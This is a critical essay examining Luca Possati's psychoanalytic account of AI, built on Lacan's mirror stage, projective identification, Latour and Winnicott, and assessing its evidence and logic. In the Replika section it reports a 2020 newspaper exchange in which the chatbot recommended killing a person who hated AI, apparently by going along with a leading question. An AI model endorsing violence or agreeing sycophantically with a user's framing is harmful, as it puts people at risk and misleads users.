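# Luca M. Possati's use of Lacan's mirror stage and projective identification to explain AI

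## The mirror stage and projective identification in psychoanalysis

Luca M. Possati is a philosopher of technology who applies psychoanalysis, the theory of the mind and method of treatment that Sigmund Freud founded, to artificial intelligence (AI). He is a tenured assistant professor at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where he has worked since 2023. He first set out his idea in a journal article, *Algorithmic unconscious* (2020), and expanded it in a book, *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2021). He wrote both while he was a researcher at the University of Porto.

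Possati argues that people build and use intelligent machines partly out of an unconscious need to identify with something outside themselves. In doing so, they place parts of themselves, such as feelings, abilities and fears, in the machine and press it to respond in kind. In his view, this exchange leaves traces in the system, so an interpreter can read its errors and biases as symptoms, or indirect expressions of something people have kept out of awareness.

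In both the article and the book, Possati denies that the "algorithmic unconscious" is a hidden mind belonging to the machine. He attributes no consciousness or feelings to machines, and he uses "AI" as a name for the field of interaction between machines and people. He says he does not know what consciousness is, and he studies behaviour because he can observe it. His denial covers existing systems, and he thinks a truly intelligent machine in the future would need emotions of its own.

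He takes the word "unconscious" from Freud, in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Much of what is in a person's mind, such as a childhood address, is unconscious only because the person isn't thinking about it, and can usually be recalled on request. Freud called such material preconscious. By "unconscious" he mainly meant the repressed, meaning thoughts and wishes that stay out of awareness because they conflict with something else in the mind.

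Possati explains repression through Freud's picture of memory. The mind has several memory systems, each with its own rules, and as a person develops, the mind translates old material into the newer systems. Repression occurs when the ego, which mediates between inner drives and outer reality, refuses to translate something that it finds dangerous. The material then continues to follow the old rules and returns as compulsive repetition or in disguise. The disguise can involve condensation, which fuses several ideas into a single image, or displacement, which substitutes one idea for another. Dreams, slips of the tongue and neurotic symptoms are the visible results.

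Possati also writes that cognitive science has confirmed Freud's basic insights, citing findings that some mental processes can never reach consciousness and that the self is not unified. Those findings support the idea of a hidden mind, but they don't establish repression, which requires a motive for keeping something out of consciousness. For example, people cannot introspect on their depth perception, but they haven't repressed it. Similarly, engineers often cannot follow what a large software system computes, but this opacity is a weaker condition than repression.

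### Lacan's mirror stage

The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan first presented the mirror stage at Marienbad in 1936. That version is lost, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Lacan*. The surviving version is a lecture he gave in Zurich in July 1949, *The mirror stage as formative of the function of the I*. It begins by comparing children with apes. At an age when a chimpanzee still outdoes a child in practical intelligence, the child can already recognise its own reflection. The ape loses interest once it finds the image empty, while the child starts to play, testing how its movements in the mirror relate to the reflected room and the people in it.

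Lacan places the mirror stage between about six and eighteen months, and the infant's physical state at that age matters to his account. The infant cannot walk, or even stand, without support from an adult or a baby walker. Lacan attributes this to human beings being born prematurely, before the nerve pathways that control movement are complete. The infant experiences its own body as turbulent and badly coordinated.

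The mirror shows the infant a whole body with a single outline. The infant leans forward to keep the image in view, in what Lacan calls "a flutter of jubilant activity". The pleasure comes from anticipation, because the image shows a unity and control that the infant does not yet have. The infant takes on the image as itself. Lacan calls this identification, which he defines as "the transformation that takes place in the subject when he assumes an image".

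The child recognizes itself in an image that is outside it, reversed, different in size, and far steadier than anything it feels. This alienates the child in an almost literal sense, since it discovers who it is by looking at a place where it is not. Lacan concludes that the ego sets off in a "fictional direction" before language or society has shaped it, and that no later development quite closes the gap. Misrecognition becomes the ego's characteristic function. He reports that the uncoordinated body returns in patients' dreams as severed limbs, while the ego appears there as a fortress.

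Possati adds a step to the mirror scene that is not in Lacan's 1949 lecture. In his version, the infant first takes the reflection for another child and tries to get round the glass to reach it. Then it notices that the mirror also doubles the surrounding objects and the adult holding the infant. It can match every reflection except one face to something in the room, so it infers that the face is its own. This version gives the mirror and the surrounding objects a larger part in producing the self, and Possati's argument about technology depends on that larger role.

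Lacan's evidence consists of his observations of infants, his patients' dreams and two findings from biology. A female pigeon's sex glands mature only if she sees another pigeon or her own reflection. A migratory locust changes from its solitary to its gregarious form after seeing a moving shape similar to its own. These findings show that an image can alter an organism, but not that a reflection gives a human infant its sense of self, and the lecture reports no systematic study of infants to support that claim.

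The mirror stage belongs to the imaginary, one of Lacan's three orders of human experience. The imaginary is the order of images and likenesses, in which a child looks for completeness in its reflection and then in its mother or siblings. The symbolic is the order of language and social law. A child enters it through the Oedipus complex, Freud's term for desire toward one parent and rivalry with the other. Possati presents Lacan's version as one in which the father's prohibition stands for the law in general, and the child now identifies with a name and a place among others instead of a likeness. The third order is the real. Julie Rivkin and Michael Ryan, who reprinted the lecture in their 2004 anthology of literary theory, describe it as the realm of drives and unconscious processes that the ego cannot reach or know. Possati builds mostly on the imaginary and the symbolic.

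### Projective identification from Klein to Ogden

In Freud and Lacan, the child identifies by taking on a parent's quality or the form of an image. Melanie Klein, who worked with children and adults in London, described a movement in the other direction, from the infant into its mother. In her *Notes on Some Schizoid Mechanisms* (1946), the infant in its first months fears destruction from within and defends itself by splitting. It divides the mother's breast into a good one that satisfies and a bad one that frustrates, and so divides itself too. In fantasy it then expels the bad parts of itself, along with its excrement, into the mother. Klein deliberately wrote "into" rather than "on to", because the infant wants both to injure the mother and to control her from inside. It stops experiencing her as a separate person and feels her to be its own bad self.

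Klein called this projective identification, though Robert M. Young (2012) notes in *Projective Identification* that the sentence introducing the name dates from six years after the original paper. Good parts of the self can also be projected. On Klein's account, a child that puts its loving feelings into its mother becomes able to form good relations with others, but if it does so to excess, it feels emptied and depends too heavily on the people who now hold its best qualities.

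All of this happens in the infant's fantasy. Klein thought the effects on the infant were real, since feelings become cut off from one another, but her description does not require the mother to notice. She acknowledged that she had inferred these fantasies, which occur before the infant can speak, from the analyses of older patients, and that the paper had no room for the detailed case material that would support them.

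Wilfred Bion, a British analyst, developed Klein's idea by describing how the mother responds to the infant's projections. In his account, which Possati summarises, the infant has raw experiences of fear, hate and envy that it cannot manage, which Bion calls beta elements. The infant projects them into the mother, who acts as a container. If she can bear them, she returns them as alpha elements, a form in which the infant can think about them and dream with them. Bion calls her receptiveness rêverie. Over time the infant also learns to transform these experiences itself. Projection in this account is a means of communication, and it depends on the mother letting the infant's distress affect her.

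Bion used the same idea with adult patients. In one session he grew afraid that the patient would attack him. He told the patient that the patient was pushing a fear of being killed into him, and the tension eased. But the patient's fists were still clenched, and Bion, who now feared a murderous assault, took his own alarm as a sign of the patient's extreme fear. Analysts call their emotional response to a patient countertransference, and Bion was treating his as information about the patient. That information is weak on its own, because clenched fists would frighten most people, whatever the patient was projecting.

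The American analyst Thomas Ogden divided projective identification into three phases in *Projective Identification and Psychotherapeutic Technique* (1982), which Possati follows closely.

- Fantasy: a person unconsciously imagines putting part of the self into someone else, either to get rid of it or to keep it safe, and imagines that part taking the other person over from within.
- Pressure: through real dealings with the recipient, the projector pushes the recipient to think, feel and behave in line with the fantasy.
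- Return: the recipient handles the induced feeling better than the projector could, and the projector takes it back in a more bearable form.

The recipient's feeling is their own, similar to the projector's but never identical. Ogden regards the successful return of the projection to the projector as psychological growth. The process can also go badly, as when a mother projects into her baby and the baby learns that it must comply or cease to exist for her.

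Ogden's patient Mr. K. had been in analysis for about a year, and the treatment had stalled. Mr. K. kept asking whether he was getting anything out of it, suggested that it might be a waste of time, and paid his bills later and later. The analyst found it hard to end sessions on time because he felt guilty about not giving Mr. K. his money's worth. He eventually realized that he felt guilty because he had come to feel greedy for expecting payment for "worthless" work.

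This led the analyst back to the patient's history. Mr. K.'s father had left when he was fifteen months old, and he and his mother shared an unspoken feeling that his greed for her time and affection had driven his father away. As an adult he could not tolerate greed in himself. He wanted more sessions but could not ask for them, since asking would be greedy and would bring abandonment or attack. So he insisted that the analysis was worth nothing, and the analyst came to feel the greed instead. Once the analyst could live with that feeling alongside an ordinary sense of his own worth, he became better at keeping to the rules about time and money. According to Ogden, Mr. K. could eventually take in this easier relation to greed.

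There is little mystery about the pressure in this case, which counts in its favour. The patient complains and pays late. But such a patient would make many therapists feel guilty, with or without an absent father. The evidence for Ogden's reading is the match between the analyst's particular feeling and the patient's history, and the analyst who found that match, after the fact, was also treating the patient.

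In the mirror stage, Lacan's infant lacks a unified self and gets one from an image outside it. Projective identification works in the opposite direction, as Klein's infant puts into somebody else something in itself that it cannot keep. A mirror is also unchanged by the child whose form it returns, whereas Bion's mother and Ogden's analyst are useful only because what they receive affects them. Possati knows that Klein and Bion dispute much in Freud and Lacan. He connects the two concepts through imagination, and holds that projective identification confirms Lacan's view that imagination shapes the human being. This connection is fairly loose, and leaves open whether a given machine is supposed to act as a mirror or as a container.

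### Whether the recipient must respond

Projection alone need not affect its target. In Freud's example, which Young quotes, a jealous husband sees his wife's unfaithfulness in place of his own. She may never find out what he thinks. But if he questions and watches her until she grows guilty and secretive, and her behaviour then relieves him of his own guilt, Ogden would call this projective identification, because the fantasy has affected her. For Ogden, the concept applies only when projector and recipient interact.

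Many analysts reject that condition. Young reports that British Kleinians do not think the projection has to affect a real person, while some American analysts think it does. He quotes the British analyst Elizabeth Spillius, who objected in 1988 that the stricter usage makes the concept less useful and contradicts what Klein meant by it. She wanted a single broad term that would apply whether or not the recipient feels anything. Young agrees with the British Kleinians, and thinks projective identification can take place entirely inside one mind, between parts of its inner world.

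Both usages have a drawback. The broad one barely distinguishes projective identification from projection. The strict one involves a claim about two people, so an analyst has to show that the recipient's feeling came from the projector. Young adds that when a recipient does respond, the projector can only have evoked a response that the recipient already had the potential to give. He compares the projector to a fly fisherman, whose line can only bring up fish that are already in the lake.

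Possati mainly follows Bion and Ogden. He distinguishes projective identification from simple projection by describing it as an exchange between two parties, each capable of its own response. This commits him to the more demanding version of the concept, in which a machine would have to respond in its own way to what people project into it.

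## From the child's mirror to AI as a stage of identification

In his 2020 article, Possati barely mentions projective identification and builds almost entirely on Lacan. The argument has five steps:

1. A child gets its sense of self from an image outside it.
2. A manufactured object, the mirror, produces that image.
3. The unconscious therefore depends on technology.
4. The unconscious also gives rise to technology, because language is a technology and appears when the father blocks the child's desire for its mother.
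5. AI continues the series, as a new stage at which people identify with something outside themselves.

Possati takes the first step of his argument from Lacan. For the rest, he needs a theory in which objects help to shape people, and he takes it from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist and anthropologist who studied how scientists work.

### Latour's actors and black boxes

Latour's approach, actor-network theory, describes people and things together and counts anything that changes what the others do as an actor. In a passage Possati quotes, Latour points out that a pilgrimage to Mecca involves more than pilgrims and their God, because cholera may travel with them. Cholera counts as an actor because it alters the pilgrimage, even though it cannot think. Each actor has an "action program", meaning its goals or its function. When two programs collide, one may cancel the other, or they may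 merge into a new one. Latour calls this process translation. It creates a new link that changes both actors, and abilities pass between them. He calls the resulting group of people and things a *collectif*.

A black box, in Latour's sense, is a fact or device that works so well that people attend only to its inputs and outputs. They stop noticing the instruments, people and arguments that produced it.

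Possati finds three actors in the mirror scene: the child, the mirror, and the surroundings that the mirror reflects, including the adult who holds the child up. The child enjoys looking, the mirror duplicates the room, and the reflections let the child work out which face is its own. The mirror also changes, from an object on a table into the place where the child looks for itself. In Possati's view, identification requires the association of all three actors.

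The child then takes the image to be itself, separates itself from everything else in the room, and no longer notices what the mirror contributed. Possati calls this a black box, though a weak one, because it reopens whenever the child identifies with somebody new, such as its mother or a brother. The Oedipus complex closes it more firmly. The father's prohibition brings the child under language and social law, and language shuts the earlier identifications away. Possati equates this closing with repression and traces the division between conscious and unconscious to it.

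On this account, a mirror alone would give the child an ego but no stable repression. Possati can conclude that the unconscious is an effect of technology only if language, like the mirror, is a technology.

### Language as a technology

Possati describes the Oedipus complex as a *collectif* of four actors: child, father, mother and language. The child wants to return to its early union with its mother, but the father prevents this, so the child's desire takes a detour through words. Child and language then exchange properties. The child takes on the rules of language and becomes able to live among other people, while language takes on something of the child's search for identification. In his book, Possati explains that language does not seek an identity for itself, but that the child "unloads" its anxieties into language, where unconscious drives find expression.

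Possati cites Walter Ong's *Orality and Literacy* (1982) when he calls language a technology, but Ong meant writing, which he contrasted with natural speech. Children speak long before they write, and before the Oedipus complex, which Possati, following Freud, places between the ages of three and five. A child also learns a language that other people already speak, as Lacan insisted, so frustration might explain why a child enters language but not how language came to exist. The step to AI depends on desire creating a technology, because engineers had to build AI systems before anyone could grow up with them.

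### AI as a "third register"

Possati states that AI comes after both the imaginary and the symbolic, as "the third register of identification". He also writes that AI "prolongs the movement of language", which places it nearer to the symbolic than to the mirror. Some of his wording can suggest instead that AI belongs to the imaginary, with the computer as a new mirror. He calls one phase of people's dealings with AI the "mirror effect", and he treats the extravagant machines of films and novels as evidence of a desire for identification.

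In one of Lacan's two kinds of identification, the child identifies with a likeness, and in the other, with language and social law. A third kind would need something else to identify with, and Possati proposes a machine that responds to human desire and can reproduce human abilities. However, he has already described language in almost the same terms, and in the book he calls it "the first AI—and perhaps the only one". If he is right about that, AI belongs to the symbolic and there is no third register.

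In Possati's account, AI differs from language most clearly in its hardware. He describes an AI system as three forces in tension: the human desire for identification, logic, and the hardware that embodies the logic. Logic and hardware limit what a machine can compute, and people who want it to be intelligent have to work within those limits. Possati calls the whole set of these negotiations the "algorithmic unconscious." He points out that engineers and logicians developed their sides of computing separately for decades, so fitting circuits to formulas took a great deal of work. Its hardware makes AI a different technology from language, but people could still identify with both in the same way.

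Lacan had his own third register, the real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the imaginary dominated his work in the 1930s and 1940s and the symbolic in the 1950s. He turned to the real in his seminar of 1959–60, as he began to question the privilege he had given to language. Possati's article does not discuss the real. He could reply that he is counting only registers of identification and that nobody identifies with what the ego cannot reach, which would make his numbering consistent. But he describes an "enjoyment" that words censor and that "does not speak", which is close to the real, and he doesn't say what happens to it when the series moves on to machines.

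### The speech-recognition example

Possati illustrates the process with a speech-recognition neural network, a program that learns from examples. He divides people's identification with it into four phases.

- Project: people design and build a machine that is meant to be as intelligent as they are.
- Interpretation: designers, engineers or users watch it work. They judge whether its behaviour resembles their own and how well it can collaborate with them, in this case by recognising a voice and joining a conversation.
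- Identification: if they are satisfied, they credit the machine with their own ability to speak, and so with a mind. If they aren't, they go back to the design.
- Mirror effect: the machine learns human ways of speaking and develops them on its own. People interpret this too, and may start to see themselves as machines, as cognitive scientists do when they describe the mind as a computer. A new cycle then begins.

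Possati's source for the network is a 2018 article by Palo and Mohanty that compares systems for recognising emotion in speech, a narrower task than conversation. He does not report what the network's designers or users thought of it, so the example illustrates the phases but provides no evidence that they occur.

An engineer could accept all four phases without believing in the unconscious, since they amount to building a system, testing it, crediting it with an ability and learning from the result. In the book, Possati adds a new first phase, an unconscious desire to split off human abilities and place them outside. This supplies the psychoanalytic element, but the later phases would look the same if the engineers worked out of curiosity or for a salary.

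The example also reverses the mirror scene. Lacan's infant takes on a form from outside, whereas these engineers attribute a quality of their own to the machine, which is closer to projection. People resemble the infant only when they begin to see themselves as computers. Possati holds that identification runs one way, from humans to machines, because he would otherwise have to explain how a machine could identify with a person. This fits awkwardly with Latour's equal treatment of people and things. Possati compromises by holding that abilities pass in both directions between people and machines, but that only people identify.

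### Whether the mirror is essential

In a footnote, which he repeats in the book, Possati considers the objection that a mother's face might play the same role as the mirror. He replies that a child without language cannot yet see its mother as another human subject, so she counts as one more material object that helps it to produce its image of itself. This reply weakens his own premise. A mother may be an object to her infant, but she is not manufactured. If she can help to produce the image, as a reflection in a pool of water also would, a child may be able to form a self without technology.

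Elsewhere in the book, Possati reports that Donald Winnicott, a British paediatrician and analyst, thought a good enough mother mirrors her child's feelings, mainly through her facial expression. He doesn't reconcile this with the footnote. Li and Li (2024), in *Enabling self-identification in intelligent agent*, cite research suggesting that infants recognise other people before themselves, which makes it harder to treat the mother as one object among many. Barzilai (2004), in *Lacan's "The Mirror Stage"*, explains that Lacan's theory challenged analysts such as Klein who put the mother at the centre. Possati can't settle the matter by siding with Lacan, because he relies on Klein's tradition as well.

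Possati can still make the weaker claim that manufactured objects can take part in a child's development. His other example is Freud's grandson, who coped with his mother's absences by throwing away a reel on a string and pulling it back. The toy helped him, but he was already attached to his mother.

### The evidence for the mirror stage

Michael Billig, a social scientist at Loughborough University, published the best-known criticism of Lacan's evidence in 2006, and it appeared in Russian in 2013 as *Лакан и теория «стадии зеркала»*. Some of Lacan's followers maintain that experimental psychology cannot judge him because he rejected it, which would mean that only people who already accept his ideas could criticise them. Billig responds by examining the psychology that Lacan himself cited. He separates Lacan's claims about what infants do at mirrors from his interpretation of them, and argues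 that doubts about the behaviour also weaken the interpretation. He finds that Lacan's references are selective and sometimes inaccurate, and that Lacan leaves out studies that don't support him. Billig also finds no evidence for the central assumption that the reflection gives the child an idealised image of itself.

In a later chapter, *Lacan* (2019), Billig adds that Lacan's references do not match the work of psychologists such as Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees, and that Lacan did not cite Henri Wallon. Wallon, a French psychologist, had already made the comparison that opens Lacan's lecture. As Calum Neill recounts in *The Mirror Stage as Formative of the I Function*, Wallon reported in 1931 that human and chimpanzee infants both recognise themselves at around six months, but the chimpanzee soon loses interest.

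Neill defends Lacan but agrees that the citations are "often vague and imprecise". Lacan credits James Baldwin with dating recognition from six months, and Neill notes that Baldwin does not appear to have made that claim. But he thinks Billig is wrong to read the lecture as a theory of child development. Neill reads it as an account of how identity works throughout life, in which people keep taking on images of themselves that do not fit, as the infant already does in its first identification.

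This defence may help Lacan, but not Possati. If the mirror stage is a pattern that recurs in adult life, it doesn't require an actual mirror, and Possati can no longer use the mirror to connect the stage to technology. He needs the literal scene, in which a child looks into a manufactured mirror and draws a series of inferences, but he cites no studies of infants to support it. Mirror recognition is also not unique to humans. Li and Li list cleaner fish and mice among the animals that pass the mark test, in which a researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror and watches whether it recognises the mark as being on its own body. Lacan could answer that the child's lasting fascination with its image sets it apart, and Wallon did report that difference. But fascination alone doesn't show that the child sees an idealised version of itself, an assumption for which Billig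 finds no evidence.

If the mirror stage is not literal, Possati loses his main support for the claim that the unconscious depends on technology, and he has no clear reason to treat AI as the mirror's successor. He could still rely on the observation that people attribute minds to machines and on the argument from projective identification, a concept from Klein and Bion.

### Black boxes and repression

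The comparison between black boxes and repression raises a separate problem. Repression requires a conflict, but people stop looking inside a black box because it works. Possati answers with *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour's study with Steve Woolgar of the laboratory that established the hormone somatostatin as a scientific fact. Once researchers accepted the hormone, they no longer saw the work that had gone into establishing it. To accept it, they had to choose one result from many that had seemed equally probable and dismiss the rest as noise. Possati says "the fear of disorder" drives them to close the debate, and by disorder he means the constant uncertainty of an open question. He considers a black box a denial of this disorder and identifies that denial with the unconscious.

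This supplies a motive for keeping the black box closed, which opacity alone does not. But researchers have simpler reasons to leave a settled question alone. Reopening it takes time and money, and Possati notes that Latour and Woolgar write of the "investment" it requires. He also reports their finding that researchers keep reopening the facts that matter most to them and quickly close the ones that interest nobody. Repression works the opposite way, because a person represses a thought that matters too much.

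The comparison is weaker still for software. Programmers usually write in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. They can therefore work without knowing how the hardware operates, and Possati concludes that the tensions between desire, logic and machinery "are repressed". Yet programmers who want to know can study the compiler without overcoming any inner resistance. Possati also mentions companies that keep their systems closed for legal and political reasons. These companies have a motive for hiding something, but they know what they are hiding, so this is ordinary secrecy rather than repression.

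Possati's most promising example of repression is the logic textbook, because it involves a real conflict. Modern computing grew out of a crisis in the foundations of mathematics at the end of the nineteenth century, when mathematicians argued over the nature of truth and infinity, and Possati says current textbooks hide this dispute. To show repression, he would need evidence that the authors leave the dispute out because it still troubles them, rather than because students can learn the subject without it.

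## Projective identification with a machine

Possati (2020) made little use of projective identification, but in the third chapter of the book he calls it "the unconscious root of AI". He keeps his reading of Lacan and Latour as a framework and fits into it Klein's concept, in Bion's and Ogden's versions. This is unusual because most psychoanalytic writing on AI follows Lacan, as Black and Johanssen (2025) point out.

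The mirror stage may explain why people look for themselves in an object, but not why they would want the object to answer. Projective identification helps explain this. Possati now proposes that people project their anxieties and frustrations onto machines and ask the machines to act as containers for them. People also overestimate what AI can do, and he thinks that anyone who recognises the projection can separate AI's real abilities from the imagined ones.

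Possati applies Ogden's three phases. First, a person splits off a part of the self, such as a fantasy, an emotion, or an ability like learning or calculating, and transfers it to the machine because it is frightening or seems safer elsewhere. Second, the person presses the machine to simulate that part. The better the simulation, the more the person sees the part as external. Third, with this confirmation, the person can begin to take the part back.

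Abilities are an odd thing to expel, since a programmer who writes a program to add numbers can still add. Possati draws on Bion's work with groups to support including abilities among the things people project. In Bion's groups, members project needs, qualities and images onto the person who best contains them, and that person becomes their leader.

The last phase departs further from Ogden. In his account, confirmation only relieves the projector, and change depends on a recipient who copes better with what was projected, as Mr. K.'s analyst did with greed. In Possati's account, the machine simulates what people put into it. A good simulation can confirm that a fear is now outside them, but people don't learn from it how to live with that fear. The chapter gives no example of a person taking a fear back from a machine in a more bearable form.

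### Emotional programming

Possati calls the whole exchange "emotional programming", and he admits that any computer scientist would find the phrase meaningless. Programming normally means giving a machine instructions, but he widens it to include people's emotional and imaginative dealings with the machine. "An emotion cannot be encoded", he writes, though it can influence how people think out and write the code.

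Writing an algorithm leaves plenty of room for such influence, because it involves many decisions that no calculation settles. Possati lists seven areas of interpretation, including what the problem is, which programming language to use, which data to admit and how to read the output. He also quotes the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg, who observed in 1971 that the size and make-up of a team may determine the structure of its program, because the members have to divide up the work. A team can shape its software in this way, but the members know how they divided the work, and none of them has to be afraid. Possati needs cases in which an unconscious fear shaped the software, and he proposes to look for them by studying groups of programmers and designers.

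Possati is candid about how much he assumes. When he asks why the split should be emotional, he replies that this is a hypothesis based on psychoanalysis, and that the discussion ends there for a reader who rejects psychoanalysis. He adds that something must explain why people split themselves and give their qualities to machines, and that unconscious emotion is one possible explanation. This assumes that the split occurs, but people may build calculating machines for the practical reason that they have a lot to calculate.

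### Winnicott's transitional object

Possati uses Winnicott's idea of the transitional object to explain how a thing could contain feelings. A transitional object is something a small child clings to when its mother is away, such as a blanket, a teddy bear or even a lullaby. It stands for the mother's breast, and the child experiences it as both created and found. Because the object only partly adapts to the child's needs, it helps the child tolerate frustration and accept that things do not appear whenever they are wanted.

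Possati concludes that the child has transferred to a thing the projective identification it began with its mother. He then classes AI as a transitional phenomenon because people ask it to meet their needs and have to negotiate with what it can do. Winnicott rarely used the term "projective identification", and Possati relies on Ogden to connect the concept to Winnicott's work.

Possati reproduces Winnicott's description of the transitional object, but two parts of it fit AI badly. First, the object "must never change, unless changed by the infant", whereas Possati's machine learns, develops what people project into it and influences them in turn. Second, the object gradually loses its meaning for a healthy child, who doesn't forget or mourn it and doesn't necessarily repress the feeling about it. If AI were like this, people would gradually lose interest in it, and it would be a poor place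 to look for repressed material.

### Which objects can respond

Possati anticipates the objection that people also project their anxieties onto religious symbols. He answers with his rule that both parties must be capable of their own response. He says AI meets this condition because it can reply "in a useful and meaningful way", while no symbol can respond. His own examples, however, are hard to classify by this rule.

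| Object | Can it respond on its own? | Possati's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Amulet | No | Projective identification when he discusses magic, but excluded soon afterwards as a symbol |
| Teddy bear | No | Projective identification, as a transitional object |
| Dog | Yes | Projection only, like all animals |
| Car | Only by obeying its controls | Neither negotiation nor a request to "be like me" |
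| Chatbot | Yes, in words | Projective identification, as a form of AI |

Possati introduces magic as "one form of projective identification with symbols or artifacts". The stone or spell contains the magician's fear, and the magician learns to live with it and tries to change the world to match the spell. All the activity comes from the magician. Possati could reply that magic is, as he notes, a social practice, and that other believers supply the response. That would explain the amulet, but the exchange would then be between people, with the object as a prop. The teddy bear raises the same difficulty. It has to survive the child's love and aggression, and any vitality it seems to have comes from the child.

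The dog is a harder case for Possati because it does respond. If an anxious owner keeps shouting at a dog, it may cower or growl, which may then make the owner more anxious. This resembles Ogden's phase of pressure quite closely. Possati excludes animals because, he says, there is still a distance between them and us. He argues that they are not born to meet this need, though people can train them, and that people do not expect human intelligence from them and laugh when they show some. These reasons concern what people want from an animal and do not show that it cannot respond.

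He treats the car in the same way. People expect it to perform a function, not to recognise their faces or talk to them. So the test that separates his cases is whether people build the thing to resemble them and collaborate with them. The chatbot passes this test, but the dog and the car don't. But this is a test of human intentions, and it leaves out the second actor who was supposed to distinguish projective identification from projection.

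A chatbot also passes the original test if producing a new and relevant answer counts as a response. Ogden also required the recipient to feel the pressure and deal with it using a more mature personality. A case in *Beyond the black box* (2025) illustrates this. Rebecca, a 29-year-old graphic designer, entered therapy after four failed relationships. She copied her therapist's appearance and speech, and kept sending gifts and emails. The therapist became withdrawn and foggy in the sessions, and recognised this as a defence against being consumed by her. Treatment progressed when the therapist described staying separate as difficult for them both.

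The paper maintains that an AI therapist could not have recognised or addressed Rebecca's behaviour. This comparison is hypothetical, since no AI treated her, and a chatbot might well produce the same interpretation from a description of her conduct. But the chatbot would not arrive at it by feeling suffocated, and in Ogden's theory the recipient has to work through their own feeling.

Possati could avoid the problem by adopting the British Kleinian usage, in which the recipient need not respond. Transference doesn't require a response either, since it means carrying feelings about a parent or another important person over to somebody new. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (2025) reports that some authors find similar situations in therapy with AI. A client can bring those feelings to a program whether or not the program has feelings of its own. But if Possati adopted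 the Kleinian usage, the amulet and the teddy bear would count as recipients along with the chatbot, and AI would lose the special status he gives it.

### The metaphor objection

In the same chapter, Possati considers the objection that his thesis is only a metaphor and needs a mechanism to give it theoretical weight. The objector adds that if the thesis were true, machines should also identify with people, which seems absurd. Possati answers this second point with his rule that identification runs only from people to machines, which he now says holds "at least at the beginning".

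Possati draws on the linguist Prakash Mondal, who argued in 2017 that studying natural language can reveal mental structures in non-human systems. Possati concludes from this that human interpretation is what makes a set of circuits AI, and that people can attribute a mind to a machine without treating it as human. This may be right, but it explains how people perceive a machine, whereas the objector had asked how something in a person's unconscious would alter the machine.

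At the end of the chapter, Possati insists that his claim "is not a metaphor" and compares it with Latour's view that scientists make viruses and trees "talk". He says scientists really give these things a voice by writing papers about them. But in that example, the scientists do the talking. By the same reasoning, people would be speaking for machines, and the unconscious would belong to the people.

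### Four directions and a data flow

Possati repeats that the direction is always from human to machine, but also accepts as "completely legitimate hypotheses" that projective identification might run from machine to human or from machine to machine. Together with projective identification between humans, this makes four types. He also separates a group of programmers from a single user, since they project different things and apply pressure by different means. The types can interact, so an exchange between two machines might spoil a healthy one between a person and a machine. He concedes that this makes the subject very difficult to study.

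The most sensible reading of what Possati calls machine-to-machine projective identification is that machines pass on, perhaps in altered form, what people have put into them. His example is algorithmic bias, which he sees as passing from humans through a machine to other humans. But projective identification, as Ogden describes it, begins with an unconscious fantasy of putting part of oneself into somebody else, and Possati attributes no inner life to existing machines. On his own terms, then, a machine could relay a projection but could not start one, and what passes between machines would be ordinary transmission.

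Possati then describes projective identification as a "data flow" from the human unconscious, which the machine assimilates and transforms. This flow influences the machine "like any other data flow", yet "cannot be reduced to numeric strings". In the next chapter, he defines data as strings of binary numbers stored in memory, so by that definition the flow is not data. His description is also hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that emotion does not pass into the code.

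The two statements agree if the emotion has an indirect influence, by affecting decisions that go into the code. Suppose a nervous designer writes a program that constantly apologises. The nervousness stays with the designer, and a calm designer who wrote the same code would produce the same machine. Researchers could look for such influences by interviewing designers and comparing their decisions, and they would not need a special flow of data to explain what they found.

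### Replika and its creator

Possati applies these ideas to a chatbot most fully in *Psychoanalyzing artificial intelligence* (2023), a study of Replika, a companion app from the San Francisco company Luka. He developed the study into a chapter of his next book on the subject, *Unconscious Networks* (2023). Most of the study is about Replika's creator, Eugenia Kuyda, and the friend whose death led to the app.

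Roman Mazurenko died in a car accident in Moscow in late 2015, aged 34. Kuyda used thousands of his messages to build a chatbot that imitated the way he wrote. When she made it public, people who had never met him confided in it, and this gave her the idea for an app that would adapt to each user.

Possati interprets the story through Freud's account of mourning, in which a person slowly withdraws attachment from someone who has died. A mourner who resists this strongly enough may cling to the dead person through a hallucination. Possati suggests that the software took the hallucination's place, and that Kuyda's attachment returned to a replica of her friend, so the mourning repeated itself instead of ending. He finds traces of this in the app's avatar, a rigid and expressionless figure dressed in black in an empty white room.

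He also connects it with a newspaper story. In September 2020 a reporter for *Corriere della Sera* told Replika that somebody hated AI and asked what to do. The app recommended eliminating the person and confirmed that this meant killing. Possati treats the app's indifference to death as a symptom of unconscious tendencies it had acquired from people.

Possati's own description of Replika contains a simpler explanation. Replika learned from 50 million Twitter conversations, and its makers wanted it to support users without judging them. Such a program may well agree with a leading question about murder, even if its creator has lost no one. Kuyda's remarks also count against the diagnosis. According to an interview that Possati quotes, she had begun to feel at peace about Mazurenko's death, partly because she had built a place to direct her grief. She compared talking to the chatbot with "sending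 a message in a bottle", and said that sending the message mattered more to her than getting one back. If so, she could have done without the reply that Possati considers essential.

Possati discusses users mainly in one passage on projective identification. He writes that they transfer hopes, dreams and desires to Replika, experience them as contained there, and so become able to "metabolize" them. His evidence is that members of Replika's Facebook groups treat the app as a friend and identify with it. He also talked to it and noticed clichés, contradictions and sudden changes of subject. This evidence supports the claim that people become attached to Replika, but it doesn't show that they take difficult feelings back in a more manageable form. An app that is always available and never judges also causes little of the frustration that Winnicott thought a child needed. Possati says an adequate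 test would have required users' conversations and the source code, which he couldn't get because of company restrictions.

### What *Unconscious Networks* changes

In *Unconscious Networks*, Possati sets out a different foundation. He now regards Freud's method as a natural science, comparable to physics or biology, and says that Lacan misunderstood Freud. He names the followers of Klein, Bion and Winnicott among the many schools that have left psychoanalysis without a shared method. He describes the mind as a network of people and things, and the unconscious as the unseen interactions within it. He calls his new method of studying machines "technoanalysis".

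This gives the algorithmic unconscious a new location, so it no longer has to move from a person's mind into a machine. Projective identification becomes marginal. Possati still applies it to Replika, citing his 2021 book, but the index has no entry for it, Klein or Bion. He does not explain how a concept from their tradition fits his return to Freud. He also changes his theory without openly withdrawing the old one, and continues to use Lacan's terms in the Replika chapter.

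In the new book, Possati says that an analyst using Freud's method forms a hypothesis about a patient's history and tests it in sessions with the patient. His main case study does not meet this standard. He formed his hypothesis about Kuyda from published interviews and a video, and it remains untested.

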